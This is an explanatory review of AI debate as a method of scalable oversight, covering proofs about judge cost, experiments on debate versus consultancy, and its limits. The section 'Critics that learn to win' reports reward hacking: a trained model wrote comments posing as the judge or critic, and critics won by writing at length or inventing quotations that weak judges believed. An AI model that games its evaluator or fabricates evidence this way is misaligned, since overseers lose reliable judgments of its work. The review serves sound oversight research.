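If Alice's final result is wrong, one of her steps must be the first error, with correct inputs and an incorrect output. Bob can win by pointing to that step. If all her steps are right, he has no error to point to. For a calculation with 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the step and 3 to check it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

The general result is stronger. Irving and his co-authors had shown that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for these problems, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

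These proofs assume that Bob can find the wrong step and that the judge never misjudges a single step. Real arguments often contain steps that only a person can assess. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models that person as a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and looks for debates that ask it as few questions as possible. This would save the person's time, but the verdict would still depend on those few answers being right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warned that on some questions both debaters may make arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would end in a stalemate.

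### When debate has helped judges

The first experiments, in 2022, found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. From 2023, researchers mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises their finding that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In many of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit came from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks without hidden texts, where the gains from debate were smaller.

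In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when a critic helps. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, with or without a critic. The score below averages the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

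| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B and 35B was only 7.3 points. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the criticism. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

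Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This suggests an adjudicator may not need all five turns of argument in critique-resilient benchmarking. A second consultant arguing for the solution didn't close the gap either, at least on the programming problems.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but stayed about the same with consultancy (51% before, 49% after).

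The improvement is unlikely to be luck, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. When the researchers combined the judgements of small groups by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%.

AI judges did less well overall. When the researchers gave them no particular beliefs to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model. Neither debater had to produce a witness that the judge could check, so a judge could easily end up judging which side sounded more convincing.

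### Critics that learn to win

The critics in these experiments were not trained to win debates, but a developer who wanted a high ranking would have a reason to train a model to win them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the model trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge approved more and more of its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic.

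The researchers then trained the model as both solver and critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, and the critic closed 45% of the gap to that figure.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, when the judge was especially weak, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The judge could easily have exposed these quotations by looking at the solution, which is the kind of narrow check the method relies on.

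Arcadia Alignment, a research team, got a milder result without training anything. They generated many solutions to each programming problem and selected those that a weak judge rated highest. The more selective they were, the less accurate the chosen solutions became. Adding a critic reversed this, but also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no detectable difference. The study covered only 28 questions in three fields. In formal proofs, one of those fields, letting the solver reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

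### Answers without a short witness

Most of these results come from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where researchers can establish the right answer. Even there, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-made labels of right and wrong answers were often mistaken, which led its researchers to abandon several datasets.

Marro and colleagues restrict their method to fields where wrong answers usually have a short witness, and warn against using it for ethics, creative writing or policy. Even in mathematics, a wrong answer can lack a short witness. If a system wrongly claims that an equation has a solution, without giving one, the critic can't refute the claim with a single number. The critic would need a general proof, which may be longer than the original answer.

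Evidence that the judge can't check doesn't independently confirm a debater's claim. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 from the debaters' arguments, without access to the articles that the debaters cited, so they couldn't tell whether an article supported the point.

In science, a critic can often state an objection that the adjudicator understands but can't settle. Suppose a system proposes a drug trial, and a rival objects that patients who choose the drug may be healthier to begin with. The adjudicator can follow the objection and confirm that the plan doesn't assign patients at random. But it may take another trial to find out whether the difference in health is large enough to spoil the result. Until then, an adjudicator who upholds the objection is giving an opinion, as in an ordinary vote between two answers.
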